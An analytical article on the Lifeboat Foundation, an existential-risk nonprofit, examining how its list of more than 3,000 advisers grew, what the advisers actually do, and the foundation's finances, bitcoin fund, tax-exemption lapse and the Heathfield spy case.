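# The Lifeboat Foundation's advisory boards and what membership of them means

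## What the foundation's own pages say about its boards

The Lifeboat Foundation is a small nonprofit in Gardnerville, Nevada. It works to protect humanity from existential risks, meaning dangers that could end the human species or permanently destroy its prospects, such as an engineered plague or a hostile artificial intelligence. Eric Klien, an internet entrepreneur, founded it in 2002 and still runs it as president. Its website gives the names and biographies of the scientists, writers and public figures it lists as members of its advisory boards, more than 3,000 by its own count.

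According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Eric Klien* page, an undated biography, Klien worked for a stock-analysis software company from 1986 to 1991, made enough in the market to retire to Las Vegas, and campaigned for a Libertarian candidate for the state senate. He started the Atlantis Project, a plan for an independent floating city in the Caribbean, in 1993 and a web hosting company, Colossus, in 1995. An older version of the page attributes the foundation's creation to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and "a life filled with various experiences". Klien sold Colossus in October 2005 to work on the foundation full-time.

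The foundation has rewritten its mission statement several times. In the version circulated by the mailing list NHNE in *Ray Kurzweil Joins Lifeboat Foundation* (2005), the threats were terrorism and "technological cataclysm", and the favoured remedy was self-contained space arks. By March 2006, when the science fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer quoted the statement in a blog post, *Scientific Advisory Board*, the aim had become the safe adoption of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The methods included "relinquishment when feasible", which meant holding some things back altogether. For example, the foundation opposed the US government's posting of the recipe for the 1918 flu virus online. The current statement drops relinquishment and opens with "encouraging scientific advancements".

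The mission statement still includes a phrase from 2006, which says that humanity faces all this "as we move towards the Singularity". The technological singularity is a predicted moment when artificial intelligence overtakes human intelligence and sets off a runaway improvement in its own abilities. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the foundation's earliest famous advisers, expects it by 2045. Many researchers doubt that anything like it will happen, but the mission statement presents it as where humanity is heading. The University of Gothenburg's *Christian Munthe joins the scientific advisory board of The Lifeboat Foundation*, a notice about one of the university's philosophers, repeats the rest of the sentence nearly word for word but leaves out the closing phrase about the Singularity.

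### Directors, advisers and donors

The word "member" causes a good deal of confusion here, because the foundation uses it for people with very different relations to it.

A board of directors governs the organisation. It has about five people on it, and Klien chairs it.

The advisory boards have no governing role. Each is a list of people under a topic, and the foundation's older word for one is "subboard". Until at least January 2008, the foundation called the whole body the Scientific Advisory Board. By August 2011 its press releases had dropped the word "Scientific", which didn't suit a body whose most prominent advisers included the playwright Wole Soyinka. The old name remains in places. The foundation's *Baron Martin Rees* page, which mentions a prize from 2024, still lists the British astronomer as a member of the "Scientific Advisory Board".

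Donors can become members of the Lifeboat Foundation for a fee. The foundation offers them books, including Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, and sorts them into classes such as First Class and Executive Class. It opens one of its forums to "Advisory Board members and Executive Class and greater members", so it treats advisers and paying members as separate groups. It says it prefers memberships to single donations because having more members "lends our foundation more muscle" with lawmakers and the press. That argument is about donors, but it would apply equally well to a long list of advisers.

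Some people belong to more than one group. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Philippe van Nedervelde, M.A. Comm., FLF* page appears under the heading "Advisory Board", though he is also a director and the foundation's international spokesman. Klien's biography has the same heading. When the foundation gave its Guardian Award to Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, in 2012, it wrote that he had been both an adviser and one of its ten largest donors since 2007. On its *Professor Anthony Aguirre* page, the foundation calls Tallinn "our board member", which most readers would take to mean a director.

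### How the list grew

The Lifeboat Foundation says Klien believes in "assembling the largest collection of the best people he can find", and it has publicized milestones in the number of advisers. It announced its 200th adviser, the writer Howard Bloom, in September 2006. The 500th was Martine Rothblatt, founder of the drug company United Therapeutics (Lifeboat Foundation, 2008). In August 2011 the foundation welcomed the law professor John O. McGinnis as the 1,500th (Lifeboat Foundation, 2011), and three months later it presented the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram as the 1,600th (Lifeboat Foundation, 2011).

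| Date | Advisers | Sub-boards | Advisers added per month since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | 200 | 23 | – |
| 10 January 2008 | 500 | 27 | about 19 |
| 27 August 2011 | 1,500 | 38 | about 23 |
| 27 November 2011 | 1,600 | 38 | about 33 |
| Klien's current biography (2024 or later) | more than 3,000 | no figure | 8 to 10, if the total is only just above 3,000 |

A 2006 copy of Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation* article puts the number of advisers at 221 in October of that year, about twenty more than in September.

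The last row is much less certain than the others. The biography is undated, but it places the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on a board for dead advisers, so it must be later than his death in March 2024. If "more than 3,000" was current, recruitment had fallen to less than a third of its pace in late 2011, but the foundation could just as well have stopped updating the number. The Lifeboat Foundation announced nine new advisers on its news page between 14 December 2024 and 1 January 2025, a rate of about fourteen a month. Nineteen days over Christmas is a small sample, but at that rate from the end of 2011, the list would have passed 3,000 in about 2020 and reached roughly 3,800 by the start of 2025. No newer exact total seems to exist.

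The most recent count of the boards, 38, dates from 2011. The announcements of 2024 and 2025 name Finance, Legal, Psychology and Life Extension boards, among others, but give no total. The boards became much fuller between 2006, when there were fewer than nine advisers per sub-board, and the end of 2011, when there were 42. The actual boards must have been larger still on average, because people can sit on several. The futurist Jason Batt, for example, serves on the Futurists, Media & Arts, Religion & Spirituality, and Space Settlement boards, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Jason D. Batt* page. A discussion among 42 or more people is harder to picture than one among nine, at least without someone to organise it.

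### The making of a milestone

The Wolfram release is a good example of how the foundation presents a new adviser. The headline is that the advisory board "reaches 1,600 members". The next sentence announces that Wolfram has joined, and the release then lists his fellow advisers, including Kurzweil, the Nobel laureates Eric Maskin and Wole Soyinka, "and many other luminaries". The foundation then turns to its 38 sub-boards and 26 programs, calls itself "a world-class think tank" in the making, and claims that its advisers act as well as advise. The next ten paragraphs cover Wolfram's life, from Eton and a first scientific paper at 15 to the software Mathematica and the search engine Wolfram|Alpha. The release ends with the mission statement and an address in Gardnerville.

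The foundation doesn't indicate which of its 38 boards Wolfram joined or what he meant to do there, and it doesn't quote him. None of the ten biographical paragraphs relates to human extinction.

The McGinnis release is the same text with a different name and biography, though his biography is relevant to the subject. McGinnis had written a paper, *Accelerating AI*, arguing that governments should support the development of friendly AI because they could not effectively ban or regulate the dangerous kind. The Rothblatt release does include a quotation, but it comes from van Nedervelde, who says "We were very lucky to get Martine on board".

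The foundation issued separate releases when Nobel laureates joined. The Lifeboat Foundation (2007) announced Maskin's membership on 28 October 2007, thirteen days after the Nobel committee had named him a winner in economics, though the summary at the top of the release calls him "Eric S. Martin". By January, the release about Rothblatt named him as one of the people she was joining. The foundation uses each famous recruit's name to attract others, and it was still using Kurzweil's six years after he joined in October 2005. There is some evidence that this works. In his post about joining, Sawyer was delighted to be in the company of "two -- count 'em, two -- Nobel Laureates".

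### Who is on it

The list includes many names familiar to readers interested in AI. Under "Advisory Board" are Kurzweil, whom the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil* page describes as a principal researcher at Google, Tallinn, and Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The foundation's *Mustafa Suleyman* page lists him as a cofounder of DeepMind and later chief executive of Microsoft AI. The list also includes the biologist Aubrey de Grey, who wants to cure ageing, and Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI. The boards' members have also included Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did much to establish existential risk as a subject. The University of Gothenburg names Peter Singer, Arthur Caplan and J.J.C. Smart among the other ethicists.

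Some of these people are building AI as fast as they can and others want it paused, so a listing doesn't show what a person thinks should be done about it.

Famous members' biographies generally have only the general heading, so it is hard to establish which topical board they belong to. The foundation is more specific about less famous recruits. Its news page put Ben Zealley, who runs web services for a longevity charity, on the Life Extension board, and Elon University's *Janna Anderson named to Lifeboat Foundation advisory board* places Anderson, a communications scholar, on the Futurists board. Some boards cover subjects far from physics or computing. SourceWatch's *Lifeboat Foundation*, drawing on the foundation's website in July 2013, describes one on relations between humans and other species and another on religion and spirituality, which was to look for "common survival strategies".

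The biographies also vary a lot in age. Kurzweil's runs to 2025. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Aubrey de Grey* page still lists de Grey as chief science officer of the SENS Research Foundation, while XPRIZE's *Aubrey de Grey, PhD* lists him as founder and president of the LEV Foundation. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel* page lists Goertzel as research director of "SIAI", the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, while TWIML AI's *Ben Goertzel* lists him as leader of the SingularityNET Foundation. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Jaan Tallinn* page is mostly about Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa, and omits the two research organisations on existential risk that Tallinn later helped to found. The age of a biography doesn't prove whether an adviser is still in touch with the foundation, and anyone can update one from public sources, so a listing shouldn't be read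 as a sign of recent contact.

De Grey's biography lists eight other scientific advisory boards on which he sits, including that of Biomind, a company Goertzel oversees. For some of these people, accepting an advisory seat is evidently a small commitment.

### What the total can hide

When advisers die, the foundation moves them to an Advisory Memorial Board and sometimes changes little else. Its *Professor Daniel Kahneman* page has the memorial heading but still describes him in the present tense as a senior scholar at Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School, a name the university dropped in 2020.

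The foundation still counts dead advisers among its Nobel laureates. Klien's biography lists five laureates: Soyinka, Maskin, Kahneman, the biochemist Richard Roberts and the economist Clive Granger. It places Kahneman and Granger on the memorial board, which leaves three. Granger died in 2009, and the foundation left him out of both milestone releases in 2011, so it added him back to the count later. It is not clear whether the figure of 3,000 also includes dead advisers, but Klien's biography combines the two numbers in one sentence, which suggests that it does.

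Sawyer named the physicist Frank Wilczek, who shared the Nobel Prize in 2004, as a fellow adviser in March 2006. The foundation also named him as an adviser that September, and he was one of three laureates in Wikipedia's article in October. A year later, the foundation wrote in its release about Maskin that he was joining "fellow Nobel Laureates" Granger and Soyinka, without mentioning Wilczek. Wilczek is also missing from the later milestone releases and from the five laureates in Klien's biography. Neither he nor the foundation appears to have given a reason. He may have asked to be removed, or the foundation may have dropped him.

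Either way, his disappearance raises the question of whether the foundation subtracts people who leave from its membership totals. It numbers recruits as they arrive (Wolfram was "our 1,600th member") and issues no releases about departures, so a total could cover either the members listed on that date or everyone who had ever joined. An independent count would settle the matter, but no one outside the foundation seems to have made one, and even Wikipedia's figure of 221 probably came from the foundation's website. Making one would mean going through the boards name by name and removing duplicates and people who have died.

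## What members are asked to do and what the boards have done

In October 2005 Klien emailed Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies the limits of quantum computers, and asked him to join the Scientific Advisory Board. Aaronson declined and posted his reply on his blog the same day. The post, *Missing the boat* (Aaronson, 2005), is the best record of an early invitation. In it, he told readers that the board included "such notables as Ray Kurzweil".

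Aaronson said he was honoured and surprised, and gave three reasons for declining:

- He was sceptical of predictions about specific future technologies, particularly the kind a science fiction writer would imagine. The foundation was promoting a space ark as insurance against "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying nanoscale robots that turns the whole planet into more robots. He thought that risk was small.
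- He didn't think anyone could say which precautions would work against events this unlikely. An ark might reveal humanity's existence to hostile aliens, and the only weapon against their warships might be the grey goo that humanity had outlawed as a precaution. He didn't claim this was likely, only that he couldn't tell whether it was more or less likely than the foundation's own scenarios.
- He considered climate change, the loss of forests and fresh water, and the spread of nuclear weapons more pressing.

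A commenter pointed out that a space ark would protect people from those dangers too. Aaronson answered that building one would be very hard. Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, had failed, and there was little interest in a permanent settlement in Antarctica, which would be far easier than one in space.

His doubt about precautions is the most awkward of these points for the foundation, since many of its programs defend against things that have never happened. The doubt applies less to defences that would be useful anyway, such as the new vaccine methods the foundation also favours, which are worth having even if nobody ever engineers a plague.

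Aaronson's reply was entirely about whether the project made sense. He didn't mention how much time it would take or what Klien wanted him to do.

Patri Friedman had a different objection. In a 2007 reader comment on the economics site Econlib, he wrote that the foundation had asked him to join the Scientific Advisory Board because of his work on floating cities, and that he refused because Klien had a bad reputation. Friedman was relying on someone else's account, so his comment is much better evidence of why he refused than of anything Klien had done. Klien had his own floating-city project, which is probably why he thought of Friedman and why Friedman had heard of him.

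### What people say when they join

People who joined have mostly written about who the other members were. Sawyer's 2006 post, *Scientific Advisory Board*, is little more than a list of names followed by the mission statement. Besides Kurzweil and the laureates, he named two fellow science fiction writers, David Brin and Gregory Benford.

Seven years later, the novelist Kevin J. Anderson also named Brin and Benford. In June 2013 he received the foundation's first "Lifeboat to the Stars" award, for a novel about interstellar travel that he wrote with Steven Savile. That November Anderson announced on his blog that the foundation had asked him to join its advisers, which he called "an even bigger honor". He praised its "lively discussions and active programs", though he was a new recruit. Rebecca Costa's *Renown Sociobiologist and Futurist, Rebecca D. Costa, Joins Lifeboat Foundation Advisory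 Board* (2018), a press release on her own website, names Kurzweil and a group of laureates that includes Kahneman and Maskin.

The University of Gothenburg wrote that the foundation had invited Munthe "as an expert on ethics", but did not indicate what the new adviser would do. Elon University did not indicate this either in its notice about Janna Anderson.

None of the recruits described a task either. This is weak evidence on its own, because such announcements are short and congratulatory, and a university press office has little reason to describe committee work. The announcements do make it fairly clear that the attraction was appearing alongside famous people.

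Harry J. Bentham, a writer on the Futurists board, wrote in an undated post on the religion site Beliefnet that he had met "some very useful contacts" through the foundation, but that it hadn't produced any useful research. He was protesting against the inclusion of another writer at the time, so he wasn't a neutral judge of the foundation's research. He was considering whether to stay on the list, and decided not to leave yet. He treated the decision as a question of whom he wanted to be associated with, and didn't mention any work he would have to give up.

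### The terms of membership

The Lifeboat Foundation writes on an undated page about how it operates that most of its advisers "don't do much individually". It adds that this is normal for nonprofits, and that its boards are "very active" in total because they are so large.

According to the same page, staff choose most advisers, though existing advisers have chosen some. The foundation invites suggestions about who would or wouldn't be a helpful adviser. It doesn't expect advisers to agree with all its positions and hopes they will speak up when they disagree. Staff make most decisions, including which grants to give, with input from the boards.

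The foundation doesn't appear to publish any term of office, minimum contribution, fee or payment for advisers, or any procedure for checking a candidate's credentials. Staff may well check people privately, but someone reading the list can't tell what any check involved.

Advisers don't have to give money. The cryptocurrency news site Protos removed the software developer J. R. Willett from a list of the foundation's donors. According to a correction at the end of its article *Lifeboat Foundation can’t explain where its crypto donations go*, Willett said he was a member but had never donated. He must have meant that he was an adviser, since a paying member would have paid a fee.

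Other organisations are more specific. The Brain Preservation Foundation, a charity that promotes the scientific evaluation of methods for preserving brains, uses its *BPF Advisory Board* page to ask advisers for help with its public profile, the structure of its prize, policy positions, outreach to competing research teams and fundraising. It groups advisers by function, with lawyers helping with governance and philosophers helping to draft positions on ethics, and tells them they may leave at any time.

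The Brain Preservation Foundation doesn't set hours or a term either, and it has recruited some of the same people, including Goertzel, Brin and the philosopher Susan Schneider. Unlike Lifeboat's members, someone who joins its board can find out in advance what kind of advice it wants.

### Evidence of work

In its 2011 release about Wolfram, the Lifeboat Foundation said that most organisations have boards "too small to do more than provide some advice", whereas its own provided "action as well as words". According to the release, its advisers had developed programs, written reports, donated money, written for the blog, made educational videos, joined the staff, started forums and organised events.

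The foundation repeats this list, almost word for word, on the page where it concedes that most advisers do little. Both statements can be true. If one adviser in twenty did something useful in a given year, that would be about 150 people, a lot for a small nonprofit, but the other 95% would still be idle. So the question is how much work the advisers do and what kind.

The programs are the best evidence that advisers have worked on the foundation's actual subject. The foundation says that advisers did most of the work on the programs and that it credits them as authors. One example is *InternetShield*, a page about attacks on the internet, which credits Akman, Tallinn, Werbos and "other members" of the Scientific Advisory Board. *InternetShield* sorts attacks into six types and looks for ways to prevent them or limit the damage. It points out that an attack on hospitals or electric utilities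 could already kill people, and it warns of a future attacker who alters what the world's nanofactories (hypothetical machines that would assemble products from molecules) produce. *BioShield*, a similar page on engineered viruses, credits only one adviser by name, Maurer, and its overview begins with a long quotation from Kurzweil.

Despite their names, these shields are documents. The foundation describes its programs as "outlines for programs that others would implement", and says it hopes to help with grants and prizes as it grows. Both bylines use the old name, Scientific Advisory Board, which suggests the advisers did much of this work before 2011. Tallinn became an adviser in 2007, so the present version of *InternetShield* dates from that year or later.

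Some advisers have done more than write outlines. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page on James Blodgett, he chaired the foundation's Grantsmanship Committee and was the main author of its response when DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked for proposals for the 100 Year Starship project. He also belonged to a group that persuaded CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to carry out a second safety study. Persuading CERN may be the most consequential achievement on the page, but the foundation doesn't present it as the work of its boards.

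In early 2009 the industry news site Nanotechnology Now published columns by people writing for the foundation. Thomas M. Powers, a member of its ethics board, wrote one about the development of nanotechnology, and Summer Johnson wrote one about "nanoink" tattoos that might detect disease. The columns are modest, but they are signed and dated, and the foundation doesn't run the site.

The foundation also offered its advisers a shared space on GitHub, a site where people store and edit files together, to develop material for its website. This effort seems to have produced very little. The foundation's *Collaborations on Github* page has an invitation and a mission statement but no projects.

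### The activities of 2025

At the end of 2025 the Lifeboat Foundation published a summary of its activities to go with its first fundraiser in six years, which had a goal of $25,000. Its 14 numbered items cover several kinds of activity.

Some of it is plainly the foundation's own work. It publicized the children's book *Goodnight Moon Base* and gave it initial funding. It had previously paid for Teachers in Space, which arranges flights for classroom experiments, to fly three experiments on a high-altitude glider. It was finishing the third edition of *Visions of the Future*, an anthology of science fiction and essays whose previous edition ran to 730 pages. It had also nearly finished redesigning its website.

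Other items report good news about people and groups the foundation had already honoured or funded. It congratulates the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton on winning the Nobel Prize in Physics a year after he won its Guardian Award, and Teachers in Space on receiving a million dollars from Jeff Bezos.

The foundation also lists seven new papers and seven new or updated reports by people it calls "our" authors. Ahmed Bouzid wrote six of the papers. The reports include a guide to cryonics for social workers, a free book about marriage as a model for relations between humans and AI, and a proposal by Brin to move the Earth into a higher orbit before the Sun overheats it, which he expects in one or two hundred million years. Some of this work is about human survival. The foundation doesn't separate pieces written for it from pieces it has reprinted, and the list may go back as far as the previous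 fundraiser.

The longest item by far is about conferences. The foundation says it "supported countless conferences this year" and names 30 events. It describes its own contribution to three of them. It cooperated with the main sponsor of World Futures Day, a 24-hour online discussion, and offered free tickets to two other events. It says "our" people or their organisations helped to organise, host or plan another seven. A scientist on the list leads a network that accounts for three of those seven.

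For the other 20 events, two thirds of the total, the only connection the foundation gives is that "our" people spoke or took part. The list includes the annual meeting of the Portuguese Society of Immunology, for example, because M. Carolina Florian spoke there. The foundation may have publicised these events, and it could reasonably call that support. But Florian would presumably have spoken in Lisbon even if the foundation didn't exist. The foundation has more than 3,000 advisers, many of them professional speakers or academics, so it could list this many events every year without doing anything itself.

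The number of blog posts is also a poor measure of how much thinking the advisers have done for the foundation. The foundation says that it has published nearly 150,000 posts and that advisers have permission to write them. Even if the blog had started when the foundation was created in 2002, that would be about 17 posts a day, and writing that many original essays would take a large staff. Several recent titles, such as one about a drug that delays unconsciousness in anaesthetised rats, read like science headlines from elsewhere, which suggests that many of the posts are not original essays.

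### The general mailing list

The foundation runs a public mailing list on Google Groups so that members of all the boards can talk to each other. On 2 December 2025 the list held 40 conversations. The most recent 30 had their latest messages between 18 July 2019 and 29 November 2025, or about 4.7 a year. The pace was uneven, with ten in 2020, one each in 2022 and 2024, and eight in 2025.

This is very little for a body of this size, but it doesn't cover everything the advisers do. Klien notes on the list that many of the boards have their own lists or forums, and advisers can also post on the blog. The Particle Physics board, for example, could hold daily discussions that don't appear on the general list. The general list does show how much discussion takes place across the boards, which the foundation set it up to encourage.

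Most of the messages announce webinars, conferences, books and magazine issues. One futurist started 11 of the 30 conversations, mostly to post such announcements. Sixteen of the 30 conversations consist of a single message.

The covid pandemic tested the list, since *BioShield* is about dangers like deadly viruses. Three threads from 2020 have the pandemic in their titles: one on what science fiction could teach about it, one offering slides on "post-pandemic futures" and one sharing an article about a Neanderthal gene. None got a reply on the list, and neither did an adviser who asked in February 2023 whether the foundation had "any sizable constituencies" that saw the benefit of thinking about strategies for human survival.

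Only two conversations had more than six messages, and both were about AI. One, which ended in July 2019, had 15 messages and began with films on the subject. The other had 22 and ran from 20 to 24 November 2025. Hughes (2025) opened it with *Panel Recording*, in which she greeted the "esteemed group" she had just joined and shared a video of her organisation's discussion of AI and human evolution. One adviser then argued that humans and AI systems should meet as equals, another agreed and pointed out that Anthropic had begun to consider the welfare of its retired models, and a third recommended an anthology of science fiction.

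At least ten of the 22 messages in the thread are requests for removal or advice on how to mute the thread or unsubscribe. Four people asked to be taken off, one of them three times. The first request came after only five messages, which suggests that some advisers weren't expecting to hear from the others at all, though busy people make such requests on any mailing list and four is a tiny fraction of the advisers.

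## Does the list inflate the foundation's standing?

An online careers network for people interested in existential risk once named the Lifeboat Foundation as a place to donate, next to the Singularity Institute and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Readers objected that the foundation didn't seem to do anything useful apart from collecting names, and an organiser promised to change the page. Their objection comes down to an argument in four steps:

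1. An adviser gives up almost nothing by accepting a listing, and the foundation gives up almost nothing by offering one.
2. Famous names attract other people, who join or donate because of who is already there.
3. Each new name makes the next one easier to recruit, so the list can keep growing whether or not anyone does any work.
4. The length and fame of the list are therefore poor evidence that the foundation does useful work.

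The first step is well supported, since the foundation concedes that most advisers do little. Sawyer's delight at joining two Nobel laureates supports the second step. The third is harder to test. Recruitment sped up between 2006 and 2011, as it should if the argument is right, but it would also have sped up if Klien had sent more invitations.

### Why a free endorsement is weak evidence

An endorsement is informative if people would withhold it from an organisation that didn't deserve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of scientists would accept a seat on the board of a useful charity and 25% would accept one from a useless but harmless charity. Someone who thought a charity had a 50% chance of being useful should raise that to about 55% on hearing that a scientist had accepted a seat. Now suppose that 2% of scientists would give a year of work to the useful charity and only 0.1%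 to the useless one. Hearing that a scientist had done that should move the same person from 50% to about 95%.

A person who joins because Kurzweil did adds very little to the evidence from Kurzweil's own membership. Thousands of weak endorsements would add up to strong evidence if each adviser had looked into the foundation's work independently. The list also leaves out people who refused, like Aaronson and Friedman. Three thousand acceptances would be impressive from 4,000 invitations but not from 100,000, and the foundation doesn't appear to publish how many it sent.

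Some advisers did give the foundation money or time. Tallinn was one of its ten largest donors, and his donations are much better evidence of his opinion than his listing is. The same is true of the time other advisers spent writing programs. The argument is about the list as a whole, which also includes people who may have done nothing but agree to be listed.

### Prestige for the cause

Others replied that the foundation raises the prestige of existential-risk reduction. Someone who thinks human extinction is a subject for science fiction might take it more seriously after learning that Nobel laureates have lent their names to preventing it. On this view, the list is useful in itself, and whether the boards ever discuss anything matters less.

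The critics answered that the foundation also attaches those names to projects that look ridiculous, which may please people who already like futurism and put off everyone else. *Spies Like Us—Or Not* (Cohen, 2010), a Nonprofit Quarterly item about a Russian spy suspect who had been one of the advisers, provides some evidence for this. Rick Cohen described the foundation's "antimatter shield" and its "alienshield", a protocol for first contact with extraterrestrials, and joked that Americans had little to fear from Russian spies until they needed the antimatter shield. He also noted that the Boston Herald had called the foundation "bizarre".

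A spy scandal is a bad time to judge anyone's reputation. Two universities thought an invitation from the foundation was worth announcing, though they were announcing honours for their own staff. The few outside reactions on record suggest the critics were right about the odder projects. The foundation may have come to agree, since neither of the two shields Cohen mocked is among the current programs on its home page.

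### How much money there was

The foundation's income was small for an organisation with so many advisers. Cohen found that it had received about $140,000 in gifts, grants and contributions from 2004 to 2008, or $28,000 a year. He contrasted this with its professional-looking website and boards of "what looks like well over 400 people". His number was a rough estimate, and the foundation's own figure had passed 500 two years earlier.

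In December 2011 the journalist Ashlee Vance reported in Bloomberg Businessweek that the foundation had raised more than $500,000 in total from individuals and corporate matching programmes, and had spent most of it on "supporting conferences and publishing papers".

These two totals are hard to reconcile. The foundation's tax return for 2011 shows revenue of $50,200, so it would have needed to raise about $310,000 in 2009 and 2010 together, or to have raised a good part of that before 2004. Other returns from the period show budgets of around $50,000. Vance's total may include pledges or other support that the foundation didn't report as income.

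The foundation was very small by either figure. Its 2011 revenue came to about $31 for each of the 1,600 advisers it had by the end of that year.

In an earlier return, the foundation reported that Klien worked 60 hours a week without compensation and that it paid about $25,000 to independent contractors, whom it didn't name. In 2011 it reported $32,500 in contractor fees and $29,800 in compensation for Klien. Klien was probably the main contractor in 2011, and he may have been in the earlier year too. His 2011 pay was about 60% of the foundation's revenue, but if he was still working 60 hours a week, he earned less than $10 an hour.

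So most of the money in 2011 paid for one man to run the organisation. This fits a description Vance quoted in the New York Times in 2010, in which the writer Sonia Arrison, one of the foundation's own advisers, called it "basically a Website, that raises money for various things".

The New York Times and Bloomberg Businessweek have both mentioned the foundation, a charity with $50,000 a year, which is some evidence that the names on its boards help it get press coverage. The timing of another article is more direct evidence. Two days after the foundation announced that Wolfram had joined, the business magazine Fast Company published "How Stephen Wolfram Is Preparing For The Singularity", which covered the foundation's programs. It is hard to imagine the magazine doing this for an unknown adviser.

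According to Protos' undated article *Lifeboat Foundation’s donations are a blast from crypto past*, most donors now seem to be businesses that want their names and links on the foundation's website, presumably to rank higher in search engines. They include divorce lawyers, casinos and cannabis dispensaries. Search engines tend to favour sites that respected institutions link to, so the advisers may be helping to attract this money too, though nobody seems to have checked.

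### The bitcoin fund

The foundation's finances become much harder to follow after 2013, when it began collecting bitcoin. *Bitcoin Endowment Fund*, the foundation's undated appeal for donations, says it was prompted by the seizure of money from large bank accounts in Cyprus that March. The foundation wanted to start a trend of nonprofits building endowments of bitcoins "instead of just spending them all". It was also interested in funding cryptography projects, because it thought an all-powerful surveillance state could become an existential threat.

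The Lifeboat Foundation's *World’s first bitcoin endowment fund passes half a million dollars* (2013) credits the fund's quick growth to a pledge of 500 bitcoins from the entrepreneur Brian Cartmell, who also promised to match the next 500. By November 2013 the fund was worth about as much as the foundation had raised in its first nine years, according to Vance's figure.

According to Protos, the foundation eventually received a total of more than 1,100 bitcoins and 190 ether, another cryptocurrency. Their value to the foundation depends almost entirely on when it sold them. At the prices of late 2013, 1,100 bitcoins would have fetched under $1.5 million. At $60,000 each, a price bitcoin first reached in 2021, they would have fetched $66 million.

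Nobody outside the foundation seems to know what happened to the coins. Protos first reported that the wallets the foundation listed had "nearly nothing in them", but later wrote that the foundation still had significant holdings, without giving an amount. The later article also describes transfers to addresses labelled with the names of cryptocurrency exchanges, such as "Coinbase" and "Binance", which often led on to other addresses belonging to the foundation. An empty wallet could therefore mean that the foundation had sold the coins or only moved them.

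The foundation's fundraiser at the end of 2025 had a goal of $25,000, which suggests that it doesn't have tens of millions of dollars, though rich charities ask for small sums too. None of this is evidence that anyone misused the money, but it does mean that a donor can't tell whether the foundation still has very little money or has been wealthy for years. The list of advisers doesn't show which is true.

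### The lapse in tax exemption

Tax returns might have cleared this up, but Protos reported that the foundation last filed one in 2016 and had been on a US government list of charities with revoked tax exemptions since 2020. The foundation was still telling donors that their gifts were "tax-deductible to the fullest extent of the law".

This kind of revocation doesn't require a finding of misconduct. According to the US Internal Revenue Service's guide *Automatic revocation of exemption*, an organisation automatically loses its exemption if it fails to file returns for three consecutive years. The revocation takes effect on the date the third return was due. That fits the dates in this case if the foundation's last return covered 2016 and it filed none for 2017, 2018 or 2019.

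The foundation has probably regained its exemption since then. Gudsy, a directory of nonprofits, gives it a ruling date of August 2024 and lists donations to it as deductible. The IRS's *Automatic exemption revocation for nonfiling* gives a ruling date later than the revocation as one sign of reinstatement. It also explains that organisations stay on the revocation list after they regain their exemption, because the list is a historical record. Protos was therefore wrong to treat the foundation's presence on the list as proof that it lacked the exemption, although the earlier article may have been correct when it came out. Protos asked the foundation to confirm its status but had received no reply by publication.

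Reinstatement can be retroactive to the date of revocation, so it isn't clear whether the foundation was ever wrong about deductibility. The missing returns matter more, because they cover years when the bitcoins may have been worth a great deal.

The foundation has Finance and Legal advisory boards, but filing tax returns is a job for directors and staff, and an adviser could easily have been unaware of the lapse. The foundation must have very few staff, since it is advertising for a headquarters supervisor near Austin, Texas, to handle "everything from financial paperwork to keeping our HQ (headquarters) clean".

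### The state of the programs

Vance wrote in 2011 that it was "unclear how far along any of these projects is". It is still unclear, although there are some clues on the home page. The Lifeboat Foundation claimed 26 programs in 2011 and now lists 12 as current. NanoShield, its plan for defending against nanotechnology, is at version 0.90.2.13. The foundation says it "has begun design" on Ark I, the space habitat it was already promoting in 2005.

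Several of the summaries are very old. The one for NanoShield calls Bill Frist the Senate majority leader, a post he left in January 2007. The one for AsteroidShield cites Congress's goal for NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres by 2020, but doesn't mention that NASA missed it. The foundation has updated others. The summary for AIShield, on hostile artificial intelligence, endorses a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. The one for LifePreserver, on research into ageing, calls it an "ongoing program" and invites suggestions.

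Protos complained that the foundation had shown no public proof of developing its shields. This is a little unfair, because the programs are only outlines, and no one could build an asteroid defence on $50,000 a year. A fairer test would be whether anyone has taken up one of the outlines, and no one seems to have. The foundation has finished one piece of engineering, a faster Windows version of a program that generates personalised bitcoin addresses. It generously gave the program away, though the program has little to do with human survival.

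The AI researcher Richard Loosemore was harsher in 2011, calling the foundation "spectacularly ineffectual". He described it as a discussion list where a few people occasionally argued, plus a set of boards where, as far as he could see, nothing happened. He added that it was very effective at raising money and giving Klien a high profile.

Loosemore was roughly right about the discussion list, judging by how quiet the general mailing list has been since 2019. He went too far in claiming that the foundation had only ever produced money and publicity, because its advisers had by then written programs and columns. The money was also modest, at least before the bitcoins. His point about Klien's profile is stronger, because reporters for national publications wrote about Klien's organisation and probably wouldn't have without the names on its boards.

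### Donald Heathfield

In June 2010 the FBI arrested Donald Heathfield, a consultant in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as one of a group of Russian agents living in the United States under false identities. He had been on one of the foundation's advisory boards. His biography there credited him with inventing "Future Map", a continuously updated picture of events that an organisation or country could expect. When Cohen wrote about the case a week later, someone had apparently deleted the biography.

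The case is very weak evidence of how carefully the foundation checks people, because Heathfield had also deceived Harvard. He held a master's degree from its Kennedy School of Government, according to Harvard Magazine's *Donald Heathfield, M.P.A. ’00, accused of spying for Russia, with 10 others*. If the foundation had called Harvard to check the degree, Harvard would have confirmed it. The foundation would probably have listed him whether it vetted every candidate thoroughly or vetted nobody.

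The case does show that a listing doesn't confirm who someone is. It also shows that advisers can benefit from being listed, though discussions of the list mostly assume that they lend their reputations to the foundation. A man with an invented past had good reason to want his name beside those of real scientists. His Harvard classmates remembered him as vague about his own ambitions and attentive to everyone else's careers. There is no sign that he got any information through the foundation, or that he did anything as an adviser.

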